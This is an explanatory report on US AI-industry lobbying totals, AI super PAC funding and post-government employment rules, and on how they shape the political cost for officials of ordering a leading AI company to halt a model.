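# Lobbying, political spending and revolving doors in the AI industry, and what they do to the political price of halting a leading firm

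## What is an order to stop an AI company, and what would make it politically costly?

AI companies in the United States influence government in three main ways. They lobby Congress and the federal agencies; they, their executives and their investors spend money on elections; and people move back and forth between the companies and public office, which political scientists call the revolving door. Banks, drug makers and oil companies do all of this too. AI draws separate attention because officials may have to decide quickly whether to order a leading company to stop. A handful of companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI models (the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude), and some of the people who build them fear that a future model could do grave harm. Officials may come to share that fear, and it is an open question whether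 the industry's influence would make them less willing to act on it. The question has had practical importance since June 2026, when a Commerce Department order took two Anthropic models offline.

### What counts as a halt order

A halt order is a government instruction that makes a company stop training, releasing or offering an AI model, temporarily or permanently. The most visible kind is a binding order on a model that people already use, because customers lose a service overnight and look for someone to blame. An injunction can have the same effect, but a judge issues it, usually after hearing the company, so the official who asked for it is less responsible. A ban on release comes before the public has the model, so the only people it angers are the company and its investors, who have spent money on a product they can't sell. An order to stop training would come even earlier, when few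 outsiders know what the company is building.

Governments also make requests without issuing orders. In 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit who could use its GPT-5.6 model, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. OpenAI could therefore have legally refused, and a request of this kind is not a halt order. The distinction is less clear when refusal carries a known penalty. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on AI, has said that the government will probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* describes the result as possible jawboning,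 in which companies agree to nominally voluntary terms because they fear sanctions that nobody has spelled out. Such requests make political influence harder to measure, because an official can get much of the effect of an order without signing one, publishing it or defending it in court, and a count of formal orders will miss it.

A company's own pause is not a halt order, because no official has to risk anything for it and the company can start again when it likes. A government also doesn't halt a company by ceasing to be its customer. Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. This hurt Anthropic, but it could go on training models and selling them to others.

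### Who can give one today

No US agency has standing power to license AI models. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that there is no single, comprehensive federal AI law. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which companies are asked to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), however, calls the framework that followed a de facto licensing system, and says the administration had still not published it in mid-October. The accord that six technology companies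 signed at the White House in September is also voluntary (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build in a means of full shutdown. A bipartisan bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

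Until such a bill passes, a federal official who wants to stop a model must use a power that Congress wrote for something else. Export control is the one that has worked. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which governs what American companies may send abroad, can send a single company a confidential letter requiring a licence for a certain kind of export. The June letter required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department withdrew the requirement after 18 days, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

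Export controls are poorly suited to such an order. Under the export rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export. But someone who types a question into a model never sees its code or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the bureau has in the past classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that foreigners can copy a model through distillation, which means asking it a vast number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this argument because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. Emergency sanctions would have an even weaker legal basis, since the statute behind them bars controls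 on "informational materials". In May 2025 the administration had also itself rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the export control list.

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, have to go through the courts. They can ask a judge for an injunction under consumer-protection law or, where the statutes allow it, under the newer AI laws of states such as California, Colorado, New York and Texas. They must show that the company has broken a law, and showing that its model is dangerous may not be enough.

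The European Commission, by contrast, has a power that legislators wrote for AI models, and it has been able to use it since August 2, 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in the Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats withdrawal and recall as the extreme case, and a company has ways to avoid them. The Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with technical talks and may then open a structured dialogue. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the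 matter. Article 93 covers the European market and does not mention training.

### The political price

The political price of a halt order is what an official expects to lose by giving it: allies, funding, office, a later career, or some months of peace. It varies a good deal between officials. Governors, legislators and, in most states, attorneys general stand for election, and a company's investors can pay for advertisements against them. A commerce secretary is appointed, so she has to fear pressure from the White House or from a committee chair with influence over her department's budget, and election money affects her only through them. A career civil servant may think more about the next job. Companies can lobby European officials but can't use American election spending against them.

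All of these orders can be challenged in court, and the risk is greater when the legal basis is weaker. Harris and Cho report that Anthropic sued over the government's boycott and won only in part. One court permanently threw out a central designation because it found both constitutional and procedural faults. An appeals court let a second designation stand, so the Defense Department may still remove the company's products from its systems. An official who loses such a case loses political credibility and sets an adverse precedent.

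An official who halts an AI company also risks blame for a false alarm. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two theories of when a government should step in. Under the incremental-risk theory, it should act only if a model lets an adversary do something that other available models do not. Under the capability-based theory, a dangerous ability is reason enough to act, even if other models have it too. An official who acts on the capability-based theory may find afterwards that rival models could do the same things, so her order greatly harmed an American company and its customers while denying an adversary very little. An official who insists on evidence of incremental risk may wait until it is too late, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread.

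An official who doesn't stop the company could be blamed for the harm that follows, which is a reason to issue the order. That blame could be enormous, but it is uncertain and distant, while the company's lawyers will call the same day an order is issued. The official can also hope to share the blame with other agencies or to have left office before it comes.

A little arithmetic shows how the two sides meet. Let *p* be the official's own estimate of the chance that the model, left alone, does serious harm. Call the blame for that harm *B* and the blame for a false alarm *F*. Let *K* stand for the costs that follow an order whether or not the alarm was sound, such as a hostile donor, a lawsuit or a closed door at a future employer. An official who cared only for her own position, and who expected the order to prevent the harm, would give it when

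*pB* > *K* + (1 − *p*)*F*, which is to say when *p* > (*K* + *F*) / (*B* + *F*).

If *B* is 9, *F* is 1 and *K* is zero, the official acts once she puts the danger above 10 percent. If *K* rises to 2, she waits until she puts it above 30 percent. If *K* is as large as *B*, she won't act however great she thinks the danger is. These numbers are invented, and real officials care about the public as well as themselves, but the formula separates two things a lobbyist can do. He can raise *K* through political pressure, or lower *p* by persuading the official that the model is safe. Only pressure adds to the political price. Persuasion may be quite proper, and the company's engineers may be right, but the two can be hard for outsiders to tell apart.

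*K* can also be negative. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), a newsletter, reported that the June order revived the standing of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed it. Clear rules would probably lower *F*. Hoefer observes that the government already tests advanced models but has published no standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. Without such a standard to point to, an official would be held responsible for the misjudgment if an alarm proved false.

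### The three channels and the rules on them

Federal law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying Congress and the executive branch. The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who works for a client for pay, makes more than one contact with a covered official, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. Under the guidance, a company with lobbyists on its staff must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and an outside firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. Their quarterly reports list the sum, the specific issues and any bill numbers, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists who worked on each issue. New lobbyists must also list the covered government posts they held in the previous twenty years,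 which makes the reports useful for tracing the revolving door.

Reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act leave out a lot. A company need not disclose which side it took. If its chief executive flies in to see a cabinet secretary, the reported spending includes the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary, but the report doesn't name the executive unless lobbying takes up a fifth of their working time. Covered officials include the president, White House staff, political appointees, and members of Congress and their aides, but not most career civil servants, so a conversation with a career scientist who tests models is generally not a lobbying contact. Under the Act's own definitions, fees for advertisements that urge citizens to contact their representatives don't count either. Companies may use tax-law definitions instead, but they must then include state and grassroots lobbying,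 so two companies' totals may cover different activities.

**Election spending.** The usual vehicle for this spending is the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates but may not give them money. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces it to two 2010 court rulings, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*. That summer, the Federal Election Commission confirmed in *AO 2010-11* that such a committee may take unlimited contributions from individuals, corporations and unions. A super PAC is also not supposed to coordinate its spending with a candidate, but recent commission decisions have weakened that rule. Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) lists decisions that let candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid door-to-door canvassing and on text messages that ask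 for donations.

Super PACs must name their donors, but a nonprofit advocacy group organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code generally does not have to. It reports to the Federal Election Commission only those donors who gave for election advertising, and the rest of its donor list is not public. An investor who wants to remain anonymous can give to the nonprofit, which gives to the super PAC. The super PAC then reports the nonprofit as the donor. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original source of the money is not necessarily disclosed.

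**Changing jobs.** The Department of Commerce's *Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2024) sets out what a senior official at the Bureau of Industry and Security may do after resigning. If she took a personal and substantial part in a licence order against an AI company, she may never represent the company before the federal government over that order. For two years she may not represent it in other cases involving specific parties that were pending under her responsibility in her last year. For one year she may not approach her old agency on anyone's behalf to seek official action. The maximum penalty for breaking these rules is five years in prison. But she may join the company immediately and coach the colleagues who deal with the government, provided that she gives away no protected information. For the one-year ban, Commerce also counts the bureau and the National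 Institute of Standards and Technology, home of the government's AI testing centre, as separate agencies. A senior official who left the institute could therefore lobby the bureau at once on a new matter, unless she had held a Senate-confirmed post.

President Biden's ethics pledge held political appointees to stricter rules. It doubled the one-year ban and kept appointees who came from industry away from matters involving their former employers for two years. President Trump rescinded the pledge at the start of his second term, according to Akin Gump's *Ethics Changes for Trump Administration Appointees*, and PolitiFact found that he had not replaced it. The statutory bans and ordinary conflict-of-interest rules remain. Under the conflict-of-interest rules, the Office of Government Ethics advises, an official with a questionable connection to a matter should stay out of it unless the agency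 gives permission. For part-time outside experts, the one-year ban applies only if they served at least 60 days in their final year, according to the ethics office of the NIH, the federal medical research agency. Careers add to the political price because the law lets officials go on to work for AI companies, so an official who angers one may lose the chance of a job there.

### The claim to test

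The claim is that lobbying, election money and the revolving door raise the political price of a halt order enough to change what officials decide. Proof that the industry spends heavily, or even that officials notice, would not establish this, because officials might make the same decision anyway if the danger was plain or someone more powerful wanted the order given. The best evidence for the claim would be an official who thought an order was justified but held back for fear of donors, patrons or future employers. The next best would be a pattern in which well-connected firms receive fewer or milder orders than comparable firms without such connections. Prompt orders against well-connected firms, with no visible political harm to the officials who gave them, would count against it. The same test applies to companies and donors who favour stricter rules, since an official who can expect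 their support risks less by being cautious. Orders that nobody gave leave few records, so much of the evidence has to come from fights over legislation and from industries that governments have regulated for longer.

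## How much do AI companies spend on federal lobbying, and what do they ask for?

Anthropic and OpenAI each spend more than a million dollars a quarter lobbying the federal government. A few years ago neither had much presence in Washington. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023, according to Axios (2023), and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year. Its registration in its own name took effect only in March 2024, so an outside firm presumably filed the earlier reports. LegiList, a website that copies the official filings, shows Anthropic's quarterly total rising from $100,000 at the start of 2024 to $1.01 million in the third quarter of 2025. The total fell to $840,000 in the next quarter and has reached a new high in every quarter since.

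Reported federal lobbying spending, in millions of dollars (n/a: no comparable figure)

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Nvidia | Meta | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | at least 0.05 | n/a | n/a | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 2024, full year | 0.72 | 1.76 | 0.64 | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Q1 2025 | 0.36 | 0.56 | n/a | about 8.0 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| 2025, full year | 3.13 | nearly 3 | 4.9 | 26.29 | 17.89 | 13.10 | 9.36 |
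| Q1 2026 | 1.56 | 1.02 | 1.29 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 2.9 | about 2.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.97 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 5.99 | 4.36 | 3.57 | 2.69 |
| Q3 2026 | 2.11 | 1.53 | 2.15 | 5.9 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

Anthropic's annual figures are sums of its filings. The other annual figures for 2025 come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), which relies largely on Bloomberg. For 2026, the main sources are Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and, for the second quarter, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Infobae (2026), a Spanish-language news site, gives the latest totals for the three AI specialists, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's.

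Anthropic and OpenAI still spend modestly on lobbying by Washington's standards. Meta spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company. The eight largest US defence contractors together spent $19.68 million in the second quarter of 2026, about six times as much as Anthropic and OpenAI. But the older technology companies' totals overstate their spending on AI lobbying, because a company reports one sum for all its lobbying. Meta's lobbyists also work on child safety and privacy, and Microsoft's on tax and digital trade. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides AI, so their totals are closer to what they spend on AI lobbying.

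### Why two counts of the same quarter differ

Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, for a total of $5.79 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts the three companies' spending at about $7.5 million.

Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods. Anthropic and OpenAI use the Lobbying Disclosure Act's own definitions, which the federal form calls Method A, and Nvidia uses a tax-law definition, Method C. Nvidia's total may include state and grassroots lobbying that Anthropic's leaves out, so a $40,000 difference doesn't show which company spent more on federal lobbying. The claim that the two AI developers "out-lobby" Nvidia is weak for the same reason. But the choice of method affects only what each company's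 figure includes, so it can't change the sum of the three published figures.

Fees to outside firms are a better explanation. A lobbying firm files its own report for each client. Congress.wiki, another site that compiles filings, shows that Aquia Group reported $240,000 for Anthropic over four filings. Adding up every report that names Anthropic as the client therefore gives more than Anthropic's own total.

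POGO's growth rate supports this explanation. The companies' own totals rose 31 percent between the second and third quarters, from $4.42 million to $5.79 million. POGO found a 23 percent rise, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. Its count is therefore about $1.7 million above the companies' own in both quarters, as we would expect if the difference were regular retainers.

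If so, POGO probably counted the fees twice. On the form, as reproduced in Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), lobbying firms report their income from lobbying and organizations report their lobbying expenses. A fee is income to the firm and an expense to the client, so by the form's wording it belongs in both reports. The companies don't itemize their totals, so this is an inference, but $5.79 million is the safer figure. POGO's estimate that the three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024 may also include double-counted fees. The figures in the table total about $28 million.

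Two figures circulate for Nvidia's spending in 2025. The lower, $4.9 million, is probably what Nvidia itself reported, and the higher, about $6 million, probably also includes reports from outside lobbying firms. Infobae, which gives the higher figure, also says that Nvidia spent $6.04 million in the first three quarters of 2026. Nvidia (2026) reported $1.29 million for the first quarter, and its own filings for all three quarters total $4.69 million, which is $1.35 million less than Infobae's figure, or $450,000 a quarter. Nvidia's own totals rose 72 percent from the second quarter to the third. Adding $450,000 to each makes the rise 53 percent, close to the 53.5 percent that Infobae reports. Quiver Quantitative, which tracks the filings, also lists a separate $80,000 report on Nvidia's behalf for the third quarter of 2025, about the size one would expect from an outside firm.

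Nvidia has been registered to lobby in its own name only since March 31, 2025, so its $640,000 lobbying total for 2024 must have come mostly or wholly from outside firms' reports. Part of the sevenfold rise that followed may reflect a change in who was filing.

### Lobbyists and clients

Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress (*Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day*, 2026). It had counted 307 in the first quarter, according to Munis (2026), in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*. Alphabet paid for 111 of the 324 and Meta for 86. Anthropic's own second-quarter report names only seven people, but it doesn't list those at outside firms. Thirty-one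 of the 324 worked for firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. This figure leaves out what companies spend on their own staff. It also counts the full fee when AI is only one of several subjects on a lobbying report, and the search terms behind it include "robotics", "big data" and "internet of things". It therefore measures how widely AI has spread through Washington lobbying. It can't be added to the company totals above because they probably include some of the same fees.

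A good part of the $130 million came from outside the AI industry, some of it from AI companies' opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants strong copyright protection against AI companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million. A society of composers and publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. Across all industries, lobbyists reported working on AI for 774 organizations in 2025, according to an OpenSecrets analysis in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*.

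### What the companies ask for

The subjects and bills listed in a company's lobbying reports are a fairly good guide to its worries. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) shows that in the third quarter of 2025 Anthropic lobbied on President Trump's AI action plan, export controls and a bill that would make American chipmakers serve domestic buyers first. By early 2026 its reports also listed "acceptable use policy" and "supply chain risk", both central to its dispute with the Defense Department.

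**Releasing models.** After the June order against Anthropic, the rules for releasing new models became one of the industry's main lobbying subjects, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that in the third quarter OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight and on cybersecurity assessments of its most advanced models. OpenAI also sought to discuss antitrust protection for sharing information. Without such protection, rivals that warn one another about a dangerous capability might be accused of collusion.

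Nvidia and Anthropic both lobby on export controls. Nvidia's first-quarter report lists the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act under trade. Anthropic's second-quarter report lists the first two bills, the rule on chip and model-weight exports that the administration rescinded in 2025, and distillation, which means copying a model by using its answers. Export controls used to concern mainly chip sales to China, but since June they have also concerned whether Anthropic may offer its own models to the public.

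**Procurement.** In the second quarter, Anthropic listed three bills on military or national-security uses of AI, along with the annual defence authorization bill and the renewal of the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

**Data centres.** Anthropic lobbied in the third quarter on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data centre developers pay the electricity costs their centres cause. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier.

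OpenAI, Google and Meta have all lobbied on copyright, and most of the large companies list children's online safety in their lobbying reports. Anthropic's reports also cover health care and AI's effect on jobs.

Preemption is harder to find in the lobbying reports. The industry pushed Congress to stop the states from regulating AI, and Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, says it lost resoundingly. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) carries her remark, also from the Financial Times. Anthropic's second-quarter report never mentions preemption, and any lobbying on it would come under an entry such as "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards". Liability is just as hard to trace, partly because much of the fight over it has been in the states, and a company that uses Method A leaves state lobbying out of its federal report.

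Anthropic (2026) reported contacts with both chambers of Congress and the White House in the first quarter of 2026, and added the Commerce and Treasury departments in the second. Commerce issued the June order in that second quarter, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) describes a scramble to negotiate afterwards. The form doesn't date the contacts, so they may have begun before the order. Neither report lists the Defense Department, though both mention the dispute with it. Executives or lawyers who were not registered lobbyists may have handled talks with the department.

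### What the filings leave out

Anthropic and Nvidia both list the AI OVERWATCH Act in their lobbying reports, but neither has to disclose whether it supported or opposed the bill. Readers have to look for a company's position in its public statements. In Illinois, for instance, Munis found that OpenAI supported a bill that would shield AI developers from liability for certain disasters, including those that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people. Anthropic supported a different bill, which would require safety plans and incident reports. In a federal report, a company could describe lobbying for either position as "matters related to AI legislation".

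The filings can't support the claim that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO quotes it from Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action. POGO also notes that some companies favour more oversight, and Anthropic, which backed the stricter Illinois bill, has outspent OpenAI on federal lobbying in every quarter of 2026. But the filings don't show that all of Anthropic's money goes towards stricter rules, since the company also lobbies for contracts and needed to get its own models back online.

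It is even harder to tell from the reports whether lobbying succeeded. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a declared expense doesn't show that a proposal passed or that a company received favourable treatment. Nvidia's lobbying grew sharply in 2025, and the president relaxed the ban on selling its advanced chips to China in July and lifted it in December. The lobbying may have helped, but so may Trump's several meetings with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which need not appear in any report. Trump may also have wanted the sales anyway. Issue One goes further, writing that access to the White House "bought protection" for the heads of Meta and Alphabet, who it says were spared by the White House from testifying before the Senate. Lobbying reports can show that the companies had lobbyists in Washington, but Issue One's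 claim needs other evidence.

Spending can also rise because a company is in trouble. Anthropic set a spending record in the first quarter of 2026, when the Defense Department was treating it as a supply-chain risk, and another in the second, when Commerce forced its models offline. It is far more likely that these conflicts drove the spending than that the spending provoked them. Heavy lobbying therefore doesn't show that officials fear a company, and even record spending can fail to prevent a halt order, as it did in June.

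Some influence never appears in lobbying reports. The head of TurbineOne, a defence AI company, told Bloomberg Government that he works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate on how to present its technology. Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fees remain private. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI, according to Issue One, and the advice they can give there isn't included in lobbying totals.

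### Small sums and large companies

These lobbying sums are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, according to the stock-market prospectus cited in Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026). The company spent about 12 cents on lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue, down from about 73 cents a year earlier, because its revenue grew twelvefold while its lobbying spending only doubled.

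An order like the one in June could cost an AI company much more than it spends on lobbying. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue averaged about $127 million a day. If the June order had reduced the company's revenue by even 1 percent for 18 days, it would have lost about $23 million, four times what it spent on lobbying in the first nine months of the year. Lobbying would be worthwhile for a company in this position even if it had only a small chance of shortening such an order, and the company could afford to spend many times more.

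A few million dollars can still have an effect because lobbying money mainly pays for people's time, and few people understand both AI and Congress. Lawmakers have introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, by a count that POGO cites. Few congressional offices can study them all, so a company helps them when it explains a bill or offers to redraft it. TurbineOne's head said that some people in government can't tell ChatGPT from Google's Gemini. An official who knows that little must rely on someone else to estimate the danger, and the company's staff will often know the model best.

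The same meeting can pressure an official as well as inform them. The lobbyist speaks for an industry that had put almost $200 million into super PACs by April 2026, and the official may think of that money even if nobody mentions it. In that case, the political risk of ordering a firm to halt depends on much more than the lobbying budget.

The way Washington now makes AI policy also favours small lobbying teams. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst whom Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος quotes from the Financial Times, complains that even written policy looks more like letters to a single company than rules that apply to everyone. Seven lobbyists are enough to reach the few officials involved in a confidential letter to one company, whereas a general rule usually has to survive objections from several companies and their critics, often in public.

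## Who pays for the AI industry's election spending?

Four people have supplied about 99 percent of the outside money reported by Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network: Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network wants Congress to set one national standard for AI that overrides state laws. A rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules, and its largest known donor is Anthropic. An official considering a halt order therefore has to take into account a small number of donors, several of whom run or have invested in the companies it would affect.

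AI-related political groups in the 2026 elections, in millions of dollars

| Group | Type | Known sources of money | Received, on record | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | super PAC | Andreessen and Horowitz 50; the Brockmans 25; Perplexity 0.1 | 75.1 | 125, later 140 (with affiliates) |
| Think Big | super PAC, Democratic races | Leading the Future 20; Ron Conway 0.5 | 20.5 | n/a |
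| American Mission | super PAC, Republican races | Leading the Future 20; Lonsdale Enterprises 0.25 | 20.25 | n/a |
| Building the Future | super PAC, data centres | none reported by September 30 | 0 | n/a |
| Build American AI | nonprofit | Leading the Future 0.5 (in 2025) | not public | n/a |
| Public First Action | nonprofit | Anthropic, at least 40 | not public | more than 80 |
| Public First PAC | super PAC | Public First Action 1; Dario Amodei 1; staff of AI companies | at least 4.4 | n/a |
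| Jobs and Democracy PAC | super PAC, Democratic races | Public First Action 15.4; Public First PAC 4 | 19.4 | n/a |
| Defending Our Values PAC | super PAC, Republican races | Public First Action 7.9; Public First PAC 0.3 | 8.2 | n/a |
| Meta's two committees | state races | Meta | state records | 65 |
| Innovation Council Action | nonprofit | not public | not public | 100 |

Most of the receipt figures come from federal filings, as compiled in Citation Needed's political-money tracker page *Leading the Future* and Koltai's (2026) Bellingcat investigation *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Adding up the receipts column would overstate the total, because much of the money appears once when a donor gives it and again when one committee passes it to another.

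### What Leading the Future wants

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC in the 2024 elections. The two share a strategist, and Andreessen and Horowitz are also among Fairshake's biggest donors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Leading the Future's affiliates run its advertising, and each works in one party, so the same donors can pay to tell Utah Democrats that a candidate "fought back against MAGA" and Texas Republicans that another is a "MAGA warrior". Koltai found both ads, and neither mentions AI.

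Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Halt orders are meant to delay development, so the group would presumably object to most of them. Its spokesperson says it wants a strong national framework, and Brockman has written that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that the group's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, has urged Congress to adopt a White House plan that would override state AI laws.

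Giving to Leading the Future doesn't necessarily please the White House, which was unhappy that the group also helps Democrats. In March 2026, a former deputy chief of staff to Trump announced a more loyal alternative, the nonprofit Innovation Council Action, and claimed $100 million for it. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found no information about its donors. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no spending by the nonprofit. One of its officers had filed to dissolve it in April and revoked the filing 11 minutes later.

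### From Greg Brockman to an ad in Texas

Greg Brockman gave Leading the Future $12.5 million on September 12, 2025, and his wife gave the same amount. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its first filing with the Federal Election Commission, lists both gifts, along with $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz, attributed equally to the firm's two founders. On December 15 the committee sent $5 million to American Mission, which then spent about $747,000 to help Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer running for an open House seat in Texas. About $372,000 went to airing a single ad, according to The Texas Tribune. The ad called Gober a "Trump conservative" and mentioned technology investment only as a way to "defeat China".

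Money in a shared account can't be traced to a particular donor, but we can divide an ad's cost in proportion to what each donor gave. The Brockmans had given half of Leading the Future's money by December, and Leading the Future had supplied $5 million of American Mission's $5.25 million. On that basis, about $355,000 of the spending to help Gober came from the Brockmans. A patient voter could have worked this out from two public filings before the March primary, though someone who had only seen the ad would have had no reason to look for them.

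If Brockman had given the money to Build American AI, a nonprofit, it would not have had to name him publicly as a donor. A nonprofit can run ads praising or criticizing a named candidate on AI. If it avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat", it only has to file an annual tax return with the total it raised, as NOTUS explains. NOTUS also reported that Leading the Future gave Build American AI $5 million in 2025, but the committee's own filing shows $500,000.

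Timing can also hide donors. Building the Future, a late addition to the network, began running ads in mid-October 2026 and spent $2.51 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. On December 1, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* still showed no receipts for it, because the latest figures ended on September 30. The journalist Matt Sledge says AI and cryptocurrency groups set up committees this way so that voters "never find out who is funding ads" before they vote, according to Common Dreams' *Crypto, AI Industries Setting Up ‘Pop-Up Super PACs’*.

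The final recipients of the money can also be hard to identify. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the commission's disclosure rules.

### Money received and money promised

Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its filing shows $50.3 million, including about $210,000 in bank interest. Two affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, together received another $750,000 from outside donors, which leaves about $74 million unexplained.

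Some of that was probably in the nonprofits, whose money the announcement included. The network claimed $70 million in cash, and its three super PACs held about $50 million, so the nonprofits presumably had the other $20 million. Most of the rest had probably been promised but not yet paid. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026, and the Brockmans had pledged a second $25 million, which they later decided not to give. Together with the $51 million already received and the nonprofits' $20 million, these two sums bring the total to $121 million. If this reconstruction is right, about two-fifths of the money the network said it had raised had not yet arrived.

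Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the announced total had grown to $140 million by April, but that Leading the Future had received only $25 million in the first quarter. Transformer reports that the committee had received $75.54 million by the end of March. Citation Needed's figure in late November is $75.1 million, which seems to leave out interest, so the committee has apparently received no large gift since February.

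Citation Needed puts the whole network's total at $80.8 million, but this probably counts $5 million twice. The total includes $5.5 million for Think Big, and NOTUS shows that $5 million of Think Big's early money came from Leading the Future. Subtracting that transfer leaves $75.8 million, the same as the tracker's July figure in Citation Needed's *Networks*.

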